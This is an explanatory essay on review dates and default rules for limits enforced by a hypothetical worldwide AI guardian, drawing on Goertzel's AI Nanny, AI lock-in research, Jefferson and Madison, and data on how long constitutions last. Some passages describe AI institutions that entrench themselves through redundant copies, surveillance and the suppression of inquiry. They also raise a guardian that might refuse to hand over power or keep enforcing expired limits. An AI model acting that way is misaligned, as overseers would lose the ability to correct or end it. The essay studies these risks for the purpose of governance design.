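# Scheduled review of rules enforced by an AI guardian, and what happens when the review reaches no decision

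## What is an AI guardian, and why might its rules need a review date?

An AI guardian is a proposed artificial intelligence with the power to enforce limits across the world, meaning rules that restrict people's technology or conduct, such as a ban on building a certain weapon. The guardian's mandate is its authority to enforce any limits at all. Nobody has built such a system, and even sympathetic writers see it as grim insurance against technologies that might one day let a handful of people kill millions.

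An AI guardian that could stop every attempt to break a rule could keep enforcing a foolish one long after the people who chose it had died. One safeguard is a scheduled review, in which someone must decide by a date fixed in advance whether to keep, change or end the rule. Legislatures already use a simple form of this, the sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it.

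A review can end in deadlock if the reviewers split so that no option gets the votes it needs. A default then determines what happens to the rule. Under a lapse default, the rule ends unless the reviewers vote to renew it, while under a continuation default, it stays in force unless they vote to change or end it. Whoever writes the review clause has to choose between these defaults, usually decades before anyone knows what the reviewers will disagree about.

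### Goertzel's AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher and company founder Ben Goertzel (2011) sketched a guardian in detail. He thought that machines far more intelligent than people would probably soon bring about a burst of change, which futurists call the Singularity, and that nobody knew how to make it go well. He proposed first building a weaker machine to keep order while people worked on the problem.

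The AI Nanny, as he called it, would be smarter than people by about as much as people are smarter than apes. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide, control a huge force of robots, and be connected to factories, self-driving cars and home automation. Its makers would give it an explicit list of goals, and it would choose the actions it calculated would best achieve them. Some goals would be ordinary benevolent ones, such as ending disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of food, water and housing. It would also be strongly inhibited from modifying its own goals or rapidly changing its own intelligence, and it would have to prevent the development of any technology that threatened its ability to carry out its other goals. Within 200 years, it would have to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI.

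That end date follows from Goertzel's argument for building the nanny, which rests on four empirical premises and a value judgment. The empirical premises are that people cannot halt the advance of technology, that small groups will be able to do more and more damage with less and less skill and money, that humans will become less able to watch for such dangers, and that a nanny is much easier to build than a machine that would reliably produce a good Singularity. The value judgment is that a permanent or very long constraint on new technology is undesirable. He chose the word "nanny" because a nanny leaves once the children have grown up. He calls the number itself "somewhat arbitrary". His later paper, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012), considers both a nanny that only delays the Singularity and one that forestalls it "eternally". LessWrong's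 wiki entry *Nanny AI* lists a middle option, a nanny that delays the Singularity until certain conditions are in place.

A 200-year term sets an expiry date but falls well short of a review. At the end, control passes to a more intelligent machine without any human body deciding whether the time has come, and there is no fixed occasion before then for reconsidering anything. Goertzel is fairly candid about the awkward cases. If people solved the hard problems after 20 years, they would have to wait out the other 180, which he thinks tolerable because life under the nanny would be pleasant. If the problems remained after 200 years, people might launch the nanny again, perhaps with a better condition for handing over control. He says only "Oops" about the case in which somebody spots a fatal flaw shortly after the launch.

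The nanny would have a strong inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them in advance. Goertzel also wanted it to be open-minded when thoughtful people suggested that it had misread its goals, though he concedes that it might misread this goal too. The majority test heavily favours whatever the nanny is already doing. If 55 per cent of humanity wanted a limit removed, that would hardly be a strong majority, and the limit would stay. In effect, limits continue by default unless the nanny itself estimates that a strong majority opposes them.

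People may also be unable to write such a list of goals correctly. According to the LessWrong entry, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that building a safe nanny would require solving most of the problems of Friendly AI, the project of building a machine that reliably respects human values however intelligent it becomes. Goertzel's case assumes that it would not. If Muehlhauser and Salamon are right, any guardian built in a hurry would probably start work with errors in its goals, and its makers would badly want a way to correct them.

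### How a rule could outlast its makers

Goertzel argued only briefly that a machine designed to pursue certain goals would have no reason to change them. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made the case at length in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), which the research organisation Forethought released in 2023. They assume artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which they define as AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They conclude that an institution staffed by such systems could pursue its founders' aims for at least millions of years, provided that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself. One of their examples of such an aim is a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, which is a clear example of a limit that a guardian might enforce.

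Human institutions pass on their purposes in speech and writing, which lose detail, and nobody can now ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have made of a modern dilemma. A digital mind could hold a much fuller record of what an institution's founders meant and could answer questions about cases they never met. The record also need not decay, because the institution can keep several copies and correct errors by majority vote. Suppose, to take invented figures, that each stored bit has a one in a hundred chance of flipping before the next check. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong about a bit is about one in 3,400, and with five it is about one in 100,000. The cost of storage grows in proportion to the number of copies, while the error rate falls exponentially. This works only if errors strike the copies independently. A meteorite landing on a data centre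 could destroy every copy there, so the institution would keep copies in many distant places and replace any that it lost.

Even if an institution records its purpose perfectly, its staff may stop caring about it. Human officials have other desires, for survival, status or sex, so the institution could replace them with AI systems whose designers had tested them in simulated crises and, given good enough tools, inspected their reasoning directly. But these systems must take in new facts as they work, and error correction doesn't help if a faithfully copied mind reasons its way to new values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could restart an untouched copy of the original system whenever a hard question came up, or brief several such copies differently and have them debate it. It could also reset its AI workers to a tested state after each job. As a last resort, it could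 forbid whatever inquiries caused the change in values, even if that meant halting philosophy or technical progress.

The remaining threat is enemies. An institution that already dominated the world could manufacture far more loyal AI systems than there are people, and use them to watch anyone who might threaten it. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that in 2022 about $10 an hour would rent hardware with computing power similar to or greater than a human brain's, and they expected the price to fall. One AI observer for each person would therefore take up a small part of a rich economy, and they think much less surveillance would be enough. The institution would mainly have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, building a rival of similar strength, or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. A strike or a mutiny could not bring it down, because no essential job would depend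 on a disloyal person. They worry little about volcanoes and asteroids, since machines could run on nuclear or stored energy through years of darkened skies.

Finnveden and colleagues regard copying and suppression as solid. They are less sure of alignment, the unsolved problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. They are also less sure of drift, because they cannot show that they have found every possible source of it. They argue that such an institution would be feasible but do not predict that anyone will build one, and they allow that almost nobody might choose to build one whose goals they could not later revise. They do not claim that it would be possible as soon as AGI arrives, or that stability is good in itself, since it could entrench terrible values as well as protect basic rights.

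Writers on the subject call this sort of permanence lock-in, meaning that some feature of society becomes very unlikely to change for a very long time. The philosopher Toby Ord has described it as almost impossible to change, while Finnveden and colleagues look at how far the range of likely outcomes has shrunk. Suppose a limit comes up for review every 20 years, but the reviewers will predictably renew it every time. It is not locked in by Ord's definition, because the reviewers could easily change it, but it is locked in by Finnveden and colleagues' definition, because they almost certainly won't.

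They also point out that an institution could be stable against everything except a few sources of change that its founders endorse, such as democratic voting. A guardian that no army or hacker could divert might still answer to a vote. (Whether a real guardian would hand over power when a vote went against it is a separate question, and a harder one.)

Human law has had less need for review dates because it tends to weaken on its own. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) observes that people who wanted to control the future have died, have failed to fix the values of their successors, and have had no way to build institutions that would reliably represent their goals afterwards. A statute works only while people apply it. Police turn to other crimes, prosecutors lose interest, and juries refuse to convict, so a rule can go unenforced for a generation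 before a legislature repeals it. Lawyers call this desuetude. Regimes also lose their hold. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before defeat in war ended it, and coups elsewhere have succeeded because soldiers joined them or stood aside.

It is unclear how much of this is due to death alone. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also report an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg in which ending ageing would have kept the average dictator in power for only four more years. For rulers at least, losing other people's support seems to matter more than growing old.

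A guardian would need no such support. MacAskill retells the lock-in argument as a recipe for a constitution: align an AGI with it, give that AGI the power to enforce it, store copies in many places, and reload the original from time to time to check its successors. He compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. The recipe would not require a world government, since two countries could bind themselves by treaty if each could verify that the other's military and police AIs would obey it. Under such an arrangement, nobody could quietly stop enforcing a rule that had outlived its purpose. The only way out would be an open decision to change the rule, which might be impossible unless the founders had provided for it.

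### Temporary commitments

In *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes "explicitly temporary commitments", in which any major new law or institution would carry a clause requiring reauthorization after a set period, for example 20 years. He quotes Thomas Jefferson's letter to James Madison on why every law should expire with the generation that made it, and cites a modern precedent in Intelsat, the international satellite network that began under interim agreements. The idea appeals to him most where people are not yet wise enough to decide well, and he mentions rights for AI systems, the use of resources in space and, more tentatively, the governance of a project to build AGI. The limits of a guardian seem to belong on that list.

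The period before a review could be measured in computation instead of years. MacAskill suggests that a law could end after a certain amount of computation, as a measure of "subjective" time. If AI researchers got through a century of science in five years, a review after 20 years would come far too late, while one triggered by computation would come sooner. However, whoever controlled the world's data centres could bring the review forward or delay it, and human reviewers, who would still learn and argue at the old speed, might face a new review before they had digested the last. A clause could set both a year and an amount of computation and hold the review at whichever came first. That would stop anyone from postponing it indefinitely, but it would not give the reviewers more time to think.

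MacAskill offers all this as an unvetted idea and warns that rivals might spend huge resources competing for influence as each reauthorization approached. He also notes that Jefferson's reasoning depends on one generation giving way to the next, so it would fail if the present generation were immortal, though he suspects that people should then treat someone's distant future self as a different person. The proposal has a larger gap as a model for guardians. A law that ends unless reauthorized has a lapse default, and MacAskill does not discuss who would vote, by what majority, or whether lapsing is the right result when the rule bans a doomsday weapon. When an ordinary law lapses, people usually return to an earlier state of affairs that they are known to have survived, but that may not be true when a guardian's limit lapses after a century of technical progress.

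### What a review clause has to settle

A workable review clause specifies the interval between reviews, the question the reviewers answer, who decides, the threshold for a decision, and what happens if they reach none. The interval may be a number of years or, as MacAskill suggests, an amount of computation.

The wording of the review question can affect whether the review reaches a decision. "Shall this limit continue?" allows two answers, while "Shall we keep it, loosen it or end it?" allows three. With three options, a body of 100 that needs 60 votes for any decision could split 40 for keeping the limit, 35 for loosening it and 25 for ending it. It would then decide nothing, even though 60 members wanted some change.

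For a national law, the legislature normally decides. A guardian would have power over everybody, so it is much less obvious who should judge it. Each government could have one vote, delegates could vote in proportion to population, or the whole world could hold a referendum. Finnveden and colleagues also consider an institution that gives the last word to digital emulations of particular humans, which would defeat the purpose of a review if those humans were the founders.

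The threshold is the share of votes needed for a decision, together with the total that share is taken from. People often forget the total. In a body of 150 where 90 members vote, two-thirds of those voting is 60 votes, while two-thirds of all members is 100, which the 90 could not reach even if they all agreed.

The higher the voting threshold, the wider the range of votes that lead to the default. Yet the default is easy to leave until last when drafting, because it applies only when the rest of the clause has not produced a decision.

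A clause for a guardian must also specify what the default applies to, since "it ends" could refer to a single limit, the mandate, or the machine itself. If a single limit lapses, people may do what it forbade, and the guardian goes on enforcing the rest. Even then, the guardian's other goals could keep the expired limit in force. Suppose a ban on building stronger AI lapsed. Goertzel's nanny would still have the general goal of preventing any technology that threatened its other goals, so it would keep blocking stronger AI. The designers would have to write the machine's goals so that the remaining ones didn't reimpose an expired limit.

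If the mandate lapses, every limit ends at once, whether minor or vital. The machine still has its sensors and robots but no authority to use them. Reviewers who regretted the lapse could restore the mandate with another vote, perhaps within days. Until then, the most powerful apparatus in the world would be idle, and somebody might try to seize it.

Ending the machine means shutting it down, dismantling its equipment and deleting its copies. The scattered copies that make the institution in *AGI and Lock-In* so durable would also make it hard to end, since one missed copy might be enough to rebuild from. If it were ended and people then changed their minds, rebuilding could take years, with no enforcement in the meantime. A sensible clause might therefore schedule frequent reviews of individual limits and rarer reviews of the mandate, and allow dismantling only by a separate vote.

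In an invented example, an assembly of 150 delegates meets every 25 years to review a guardian's ban on microscopic machines that copy themselves. It takes 90 votes either to keep the ban for another 25 years or to end it. The founders considered two drafts of the review clause that differed only in the default, which applies if neither side reaches 90 votes. Under draft A the ban ends, and under draft B it continues until the next review.

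At the review, 80 delegates vote to keep the ban and 70 vote to end it. Under draft A, the guardian stops enforcing the ban at midnight and anyone may start building, although most delegates wanted to keep it. Under draft B, the ban stays in force for another 25 years. If 70 delegates had voted to keep the ban and 80 to end it, each draft would give the same result as before, and draft B would be the one that went against the majority. When all 150 delegates vote, any count from 61 to 89 in favour of the ban produces a deadlock, and the outcome then depends only on which draft is in force. This means 61 delegates are enough to end the ban under draft A or to preserve it under draft B.

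## Should each generation have to approve its laws afresh?

Thomas Jefferson thought that every law should end on a fixed date unless living people renewed it. In 1789 he was the American minister in Paris, where the French were writing a constitution. He argued in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, his letter of 6 September, that one generation has no right to bind another. Madison, who had helped to write the new American constitution, replied five months later with most of the objections that people still raise. The two men were arguing over whether laws should lapse or continue by default.

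### The earth belongs to the living

Jefferson started from the principle that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the legal right to use a property and take what it yields without owning it or using it up. He held that the dead have no rights over the earth. When a man dies, his land returns to society, and his heir or creditor gets it only because society has made a law that says so. So no man has a natural right to leave his land burdened with his debts. If he did have that right, he could spend in one lifetime what the land would yield over several.

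Jefferson then extended this argument to whole generations. He held that a society's rights are only the sum of its members' rights, so a generation cannot burden its successors either. He imagined a generation whose members all come of age at 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. At 21 they could take on debts lasting 34 years, at 22 debts lasting 33, and at 54 only debts they could clear within a year. He thought a dead generation has even less hold over the living than a dead father has over his son, because father and son belong to one society, whose laws can make the son pay his father's debts, whereas no authority stands over two successive generations. In his view, they relate to each other as independent nations do.

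Real generations overlap, so Jefferson asked how long it takes for half of the adults alive on a given day to die. He used a table by the French naturalist Buffon, which gave the ages at 23,994 deaths, and imagined a society in which that many people are born each year and die at those ages. Its population would always be 617,703, of whom 348,417 would be over 21. Half of those adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. By then, half of the adults would have come of age since the decision, and the authority of the majority that made it would end.

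Jefferson illustrated the danger with a hypothetical swindle. Suppose the French under Louis XV had borrowed from Genoa to spend on food and drink, on terms that required no interest for 19 years and 12⅝ per cent a year forever after. That rate comes from compounding at 5 per cent. An unpaid debt grows to about two and a half times its size in 19 years, and 5 per cent of the larger sum is 12⅝ per cent of the original. The bill would fall to people who had no part in the bargain, and Jefferson thought they owed nothing.

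He argued that the same reasoning covers laws, because government deals only with persons and property, and the living are masters of both. He concluded that every constitution and law expires after 19 years, and that enforcing one for longer "is an act of force, and not of right".

The argument is based on each individual's rights but relies on a head count, and that count favours old laws more than it seems to. Jefferson asked when half of the original adults would be dead, however they had voted. Suppose 60 per cent of adults approve a law, and its supporters and opponents die at the same rate. Once more than a sixth of the original adults have died and been replaced by newcomers, fewer than half of the living will have voted for it. With Jefferson's average of 34 years of adult life, that takes about six years.

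### Why the power of repeal is "not an equivalent"

Jefferson concluded that a law with an end date is "much more manageable than one which needs a repeal". He expected some to object that the living can repeal any law they dislike, which leaves them as free as if it had expired. He answered that anyone who makes this objection already admits that the living have a right to be rid of the law. He also denied that the power to repeal a law is equivalent to having it expire. It might be if a majority could always get its way fairly and without hindrance, but he said no form of government allows that. The people cannot all assemble, their representation is unequal and corrupt, and every proposal must pass various checks. Factions capture the public councils, and private interests lead members astray.

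Jefferson's point is about which side has to overcome the obstacles to passing a law. Suppose 55 per cent of a country wants to end a ban, but a repeal bill must first get past a committee whose chairman likes the ban. If the ban continues by default, the chairman can save it by doing nothing, but if it lapses by default, its supporters have to get a renewal through the legislature before it expires.

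The default therefore matters only to the extent that there are obstacles to a decision. If the threshold were 76 votes instead of 90, the hypothetical 150-delegate assembly described earlier would deadlock only on a 75–75 tie, assuming everyone voted. The power to repeal laws would then be nearly equivalent to automatic expiry, as Jefferson allowed it might be under a perfect government.

### Madison's objections

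Madison called the idea a great one but doubted that it was compatible "with the course of human affairs". In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (4 February 1790), he divided a society's acts into constitutions, laws containing promises that the legislature may not revoke at will, and ordinary laws. He thought expiry would damage each in a different way.

People respect a constitution partly because it is old, and Madison thought that even the most rational government benefits from this prejudice. A government that came up for revision every 19 years would lose that respect. The approaching date would also create factions that might not otherwise exist. And if the government expired unless it was renewed, the renewal might not come in time, leaving a period with no lawful government.

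Promises such as public debts raised a question of fairness. The living inherit land that the dead have improved, and Madison thought that whoever benefits from the improvements should carry out the wishes that came with them. Some debts also serve people not yet born. He gave the example of borrowing to repel a conquest, which would harm many generations, and added that the United States had perhaps taken on its own debt mainly for the sake of posterity. Nineteen years might not be long enough to repay either kind of debt. His rule was that the burdens the dead leave to the living must not exceed the benefits they pass on, and he admitted that few of the burdens nations had inherited would meet it.

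Madison worried that letting ordinary laws expire would unsettle property. A farmer owns a field because of laws on sale and inheritance, and he would lose his title if those laws lapsed. People who wanted the old titles back would then fight people who wanted new ones. The harm would start years before the laws expired, because a field whose title might vanish sells for less and its owner has little reason to drain it. The uncertainty would mainly benefit shrewd and enterprising people.

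Madison granted that the obstacles to passing laws make repeal a weaker protection against oppression than expiry. But the same obstacles can prevent renewal, which raises the risk of anarchy when laws expire. Article 5 of the American constitution, quoted in full in Jörg Tremmel's *Whose constitution?* (2019), requires three-quarters of the states to approve an amendment, so 13 of today's 50 can block one. If the whole constitution also expired every 19 years unless three-quarters of the states renewed it, 13 states could abolish it by refusing to renew. Jefferson could fairly answer that he wanted renewal by simple majority. That would remove the 13 states' veto, but the majority would still have to act through the corrupt and divided councils he had just described. Whether it is worse to be stuck with a bad law or to lose a good one depends on the law.

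Madison thought the only solution was tacit assent, the doctrine that people who do not object to an established law have agreed to it. He argued that Jefferson needed this doctrine too, because Jefferson relied on majority rule. Madison reasoned that a majority has no natural right to rule a minority, so people must first agree unanimously to majority rule. People who come of age later have taken no part in that agreement. If their silence does not count as assent, then either everyone must unanimously pass every law again whenever somebody comes of age, or each newcomer must expressly accept majority rule.

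This is a strong reply to Jefferson, but it does not show that silence is agreement. Shai Agmon's *Could Present Laws Legitimately Bind Future Generations?* (2016) retells an example that supports Jefferson, drawing on the political philosopher Michael Otsuka's account of the exchange. If a foreign country declared its laws to be in force in the United States and let Americans repeal them by majority vote, Americans would hardly think the laws had authority over them just because they had not yet repealed them. If generations are like separate nations, inherited laws are in the same position.

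Despite his objections, Madison ended the letter by saying that it would give him "singular pleasure" to see the United States announce the principle, though he had little hope of this happening. He thought it would help keep each generation from imposing unjust or unnecessary burdens on its successors.

### What Jefferson asked for in 1816

By 1816 Jefferson had retired and Virginia's constitution was 40 years old. Samuel Kercheval, who had written a pamphlet on reforming it, asked for his opinion. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to Samuel Kercheval* (1816), Jefferson repeated his argument from mortality. He reckoned that two-thirds of the adults alive when Virginia adopted its constitution had died, and said that the dead are nothing and "nothing cannot own something".

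But his demand was weaker than before. He wanted the constitution to provide for its own revision at stated periods, so that the people would have a "solemn opportunity" every 19 or 20 years to adapt it to their circumstances. He did not advocate "frequent and untried changes", and thought it better to put up with moderate imperfections. He did not propose in the letter that the constitution should lapse if the people let the opportunity pass. Tremmel recounts that the Girondins, a faction in the French Revolution, had drafted something similar in 1793. Their draft declared that a people may always change its constitution and that one generation may not subject later ones to its laws, but it never took effect. Several American states later adopted scheduled votes in the spirit of the 1816 letter.

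Jefferson was now asking for compulsory review with a continuation default. He tried to remove one of the obstacles he had listed in 1789, that the people cannot assemble, by proposing to divide counties into wards small enough for every citizen to attend meetings. On a question such as this, the mayor of each ward would call the citizens together, take a yes or no vote, and send the count upwards. But a faction might still control the convention that followed, or its delegates might split. The old constitution would then remain in effect by default, although by his own earlier argument enforcing it had become an act of force. He did not say why he had settled for this weaker rule. He may have thought that, with a fair count of the citizens, the remaining obstacles would be too few to matter.

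The letter also gives a reason for review that does not depend on anyone dying. Knowledge grows and opinions change, and Jefferson thought institutions had to keep pace. He compared a society living under its ancestors' arrangements to a man made to wear the coat that fitted him as a boy.

### How long is a generation now?

Buffon's table described people who died young by modern standards. After *T* years, the surviving members of today's electorate are the people aged 21 + *T* or more. If the population's size and death rates stay constant, half of that electorate has died when 21 + *T* equals the median age of adults. Jefferson's 18 years and 8 months therefore implies that half of the adults in his imaginary society were under 39 years and 8 months old.

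Agmon reports that Otsuka raised the figure to 20 years to match current life expectancy. That seems too low for any country where people usually live into old age. As a rough model, suppose that the same number of people turn 21 each year and that all of them die at 80. Adults' ages are then spread evenly from 21 to 80, so half of the adults are dead after 29½ years. If people come of age at 18, this takes 31 years.

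The model is crude, because some people die at 50 and others at 95, but it comes close to Jefferson's own result. He assumed that adults lived to 55 on average. If they all died at exactly that age, the model would give 17 years, less than two years short of the figure he got from the full table. With today's lifespans, Jefferson would probably want laws to expire about every 30 years. By any of these figures, the 200-year term that Goertzel gave his AI Nanny is far too long, since everyone who voted for the launch would have been dead for about a century when it ended.

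Longer lives would lengthen the interval further. If everybody died at 150, half of the adults would be dead after 64½ years. If medicine stopped ageing and each adult had a one in a thousand chance of dying in any year, half would be dead after about 693 years. MacAskill remarks that Jefferson's reasoning fails for an immortal generation. That is the limiting case, in which laws would never expire.

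If people lived for centuries, the claim that the dead rule the living would no longer hold. A woman of 300 who voted for a law at 30 cannot complain that her ancestors imposed it on her. The few people who came of age after the vote could complain, but they might remain a small minority for centuries, and a rule based on majorities would not help them. The argument against relying on repeal would still hold, because factions and bribery could still prevent it, and a faction whose members never aged might control a council indefinitely. The comparison with the boy's coat would also still apply. For very long-lived people, then, the interval between reviews would have to depend on how fast knowledge and dangers change rather than on a mortality table.

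### Consent and its difficulties

In the last chapter of *Libertarianism Without Inequality* (2003), Otsuka took up Jefferson's problem and tried to rescue tacit consent by arguing that living in a country shows consent only if a person could reasonably have left. According to Agmon, Otsuka set three conditions for this: everyone must have a fair enough share of the world's resources to be able to move, there must be enough different political societies to choose from, and some body above them must settle boundaries and disputes. No existing state meets these conditions. In *If the past is another country, how about a declaration of independence?* (2004), the philosopher Chris Bertram wondered whether such demanding conditions were a reductio of the idea that legitimacy comes from consent. The political theorist Jacob Levy commented beneath the essay that the problem is specific to consent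 theory, and that we must give up either the theory or the claim that any state is legitimate.

A worldwide guardian would fail Otsuka's test even in a perfectly equal world. Nobody could move out of its reach, so staying could never count as agreeing to its limits. Likewise, people cannot leave their own period of history. Axel Gosseries (2015), in *Les générations, le fleuve et l'océan*, lists this immobility in time among the features that distinguish relations between generations from relations between nations.

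Agmon argues that re-enactment every 19 years would not obtain everyone's consent either. Someone who comes of age the day after a vote must live under laws chosen by others for almost 19 years before the next one. Agmon calls these people the lost generation. People who vote and lose, or who don't vote, have not necessarily consented, because under consent theory a majority can bind only those who have accepted majority rule. Voting does not prove that acceptance, since someone may vote only to limit the harm done to them by a government they have never accepted.

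Tremmel replies that one lost generation is better than many. He adds that ordinary elections every four or five years have the same fault on a smaller scale, and that the remedy for young people who want to take part is a flexible voting age. His reply seems right, but by treating legitimacy as something a state can have more or less of, he gives up the claim that periodic renewal makes a law legitimate for everybody. Agmon finds this view awkward for Jefferson, because if the aim is to have as few people as possible ruled without their consent, the best arrangement is no government at all. He concludes that supporters of periodic renewal need reasons other than consent, and allows that there may be good ones.

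Holding votes more often would shrink the lost generation, but the dangers Madison described would recur more often. Philosophers disagree about how serious those dangers are. Agmon reports that Victor Muñiz-Fraticelli expects even a 19-year cycle to discourage long projects and set off violent struggles as each date approaches. Otsuka thinks this is too gloomy, because the parliaments of Britain and Israel can change their constitutional rules by a simple majority yet seldom make drastic changes. But British laws stay in force when Parliament does nothing, whereas under Jefferson's rule they would expire, so this evidence does not fully answer the objection.

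Much of the dispute is over whether instability makes a government illegitimate or merely bad. In *Sovereignty across living generations*, Gosseries (2025) responds to the philosopher Alessandro Ferrara, who imagines six successive generations each remaking the whole constitution and thinks something must be wrong with the legitimacy of such a state. Gosseries agrees that such upheaval could be harmful, since it is costly and discourages investment, but he denies that it wrongs the dead. In his view, people should have power over a decision in proportion to how much it affects them, and today's decisions do not affect the dead. The living may still choose to follow inherited amendment rules because a stable constitution is useful. Someone can therefore accept both Jefferson's premise that the dead have no authority and Madison's warnings about expiry.

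Tremmel's practical proposal is close to that of the 1816 letter. He recommends constitutional reform commissions at fixed intervals, with the constitution continuing by default. He also cites the legal scholar Yaniv Roznai, who examined 735 past and present constitutions and found that 28 per cent contained some clause that no procedure could alter. The most common subject of these clauses is the system of government, and fewer than 30 per cent of those in force since the Second World War protected basic rights. Roznai found no constitution that was unalterable as a whole. A machine that held to a fixed list of goals and prevented anyone from changing the list would therefore differ from every constitution he examined.

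### How long constitutions actually last

In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton counted 792 constitutional systems in independent states between 1789 and 2006. New constitutions had replaced 518 of them, 82 had been formally suspended, and 192 were still in force. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), they report that only half of constitutions last longer than 19 years, and in the concluding chapter they call Jefferson's proposal "uncannily prescient".

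The figure is often quoted as the average life of a constitution, but it is a median from a statistical model that allows for constitutions still in force. Another version of *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* gives a mean of 17 years. The figure is also worldwide, and lifespans differ greatly between regions, as Brian Christopher Jones (2025) found in *Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?*. He averaged observed lives, including those of constitutions still in force, which will get longer.

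| Region | Mean observed life of a constitution |
|---|---|
| Western Europe, the United States and Canada | 43 years |
| Oceania | 52 years |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 15 years |

The match with Jefferson's 19 years is probably a coincidence. He was predicting when a new majority would have come of age, while Elkins and colleagues trace most replacements to ambitious rulers and to shocks such as war. Some replacements look little like a generation choosing its own laws. Getúlio Vargas scrapped Brazil's constitution in 1937, when it was three years old, because it would have stopped him from standing for re-election. The Dominican Republic had adopted 29 constitutions since 1844, the most of any country, under what Elkins and colleagues describe as consistently authoritarian government.

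Elkins and colleagues also found that constitutions tend to last longer when they are easy to amend and when the public helped adopt them. This favours the "periodical repairs" Jefferson proposed in his 1816 letter. The risk of replacement generally falls as a constitution ages, which fits Madison's belief that age brings respect. But the risk would also fall if the weakest constitutions failed early and only the sturdier ones remained.

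How the risk of replacement changes with a constitution's age is somewhat uncertain. In *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), Elkins gave a curve in which the risk rises to about 27 replacements per 1,000 constitutions a year at age 15, then falls to 20 per 1,000 by age 50. At those rates, at least about 59 per cent would survive for 19 years, so the curve does not fit a median lifespan of 19 years. In any case, nearly all of these constitutions continued by default, so their histories cannot show how one that expired unless renewed would have fared.

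### Debts for repelling a conquest

Jefferson's 19-year limit would have stopped a state from borrowing more than it could repay in that time. At 5 per cent interest, a country able to pay 1 million livres a year can borrow about 17.2 million if it has 40 years to repay, but only about 12.1 million if it has 19. Jefferson welcomed this because he thought easy credit encouraged wars. The limit would restrain a king who wanted to conquer his neighbours, but it would equally restrain neighbours borrowing to defend themselves. Madison's example of a loan to repel a conquest is powerful because the grandchildren, who would have had no vote on the loan, have the most to lose from the conquest.

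Some limits that people might want a guardian to enforce resemble the defensive loan. The ban on self-copying machines from the earlier example deprives later generations of whatever good the machines might have done, but it also keeps the machines from overrunning the world those generations inherit. By Madison's rule, the founders may bind their successors to the ban as long as its benefit outweighs that loss. If somebody invented a reliable defence against the machines, the benefit would vanish but the loss would remain. Unlike a debt, which payments reduce to zero, a ban does not shrink over time, so somebody has to weigh the benefit against the loss again periodically. Madison's rule therefore justifies binding people who are not yet born and also gives a reason for regular review.

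Jefferson's own premise supports the same conclusion. Someone with a usufruct may enjoy an estate but may not destroy it. A generation that let the ban lapse and released machines that nobody could recall would wrong its successors more seriously than the spendthrift kings Jefferson condemned, because successors can disown a debt. Under Gosseries's principle that power should follow effects, the dead get no vote because the decision cannot affect them, but the principle also suggests that the living should not decide an irreversible matter as if it concerned only themselves.

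Any founder can claim to be protecting future generations, and one who wants a rule to last forever has an incentive to call what it forbids irreversible. *Constitutions and Future Generations* points out that stronger guarantees for future people's rights also restrict those people's sovereignty. *Legitimate Intergenerational Constitutionalism* raises the worry that such provisions cannot adapt to changed circumstances and interests. Gosseries defends some constitutional rigidity for the sake of later generations in *The intergenerational case for constitutional rigidity* (2014). He also holds that people may have a duty to pass on good institutions, but he does not think their successors have to regard themselves as bound by them. On this view, successors could depart from inherited rules once the reasons for keeping them have gone. People living under an AI guardian could do so only if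 its makers had provided for a review and built the guardian to obey the result.

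## What happens when voters are asked on a schedule whether to reopen a constitution?

When Jefferson wrote to Madison in 1789, Pennsylvania had already tried a scheduled review of its constitution, with poor results. Under the constitution of 1776, voters elected two censors in Philadelphia and two in each county every seven years. The censors formed the Council of Censors, which sat for up to a year. It inquired whether the legislature and the executive had kept to the constitution and whether officials had raised and spent taxes properly. It could censure officials, order impeachments and recommend the repeal of laws. Only the council could call a convention to amend the constitution, and this required the votes of two-thirds of all the censors elected, so an absence had the same effect as a vote against.

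The constitution gave most power to a single elected chamber and provided for no governor. The Republicans, a party unrelated to today's, wanted a second chamber and a governor, while their opponents, the Constitutionalists, wanted to keep the constitution as it was. When the first council met in November 1783, the Republicans had a majority for change but not the required two-thirds. The council adjourned in January and met again in June 1784. By then changes in membership and attendance had given the Constitutionalists the majority, and they voted against a convention, so the constitution continued by default.

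### What Madison made of Pennsylvania

In Federalist 50 (1788), one of the essays urging New Yorkers to ratify the US constitution, Madison used Pennsylvania as evidence against periodic reviews. (Historians long disputed whether he or Alexander Hamilton wrote it.) He first argued that frequent reviews would judge recent measures while tempers were still hot, and that the prospect of a distant review would restrain nobody. He doubted that an assembly bent on some favourite project would stop because censors might condemn it "ten, fifteen, or twenty years" later, by which time the abuse would have done its harm or taken root.

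Madison noted that the council's leading members also led the two parties. Two had been vice-presidents of the state during the seven years under review, and others had sat in the executive council or the assembly, so they were judging measures they had promoted or opposed. The same members opposed each other on question after question, which Madison took as proof that passion had decided the votes. He also doubted that the council's rulings had changed anything. In one case, he believed, the legislature had rejected the council's reading of the constitution and got its way.

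He thought barring former officials from the council would not have helped, because the parties would have sent less able men instead. He also expected the reply that Pennsylvania had been unusually divided in 1783, and answered that no free state would ever be without parties and that nobody should want one to be.

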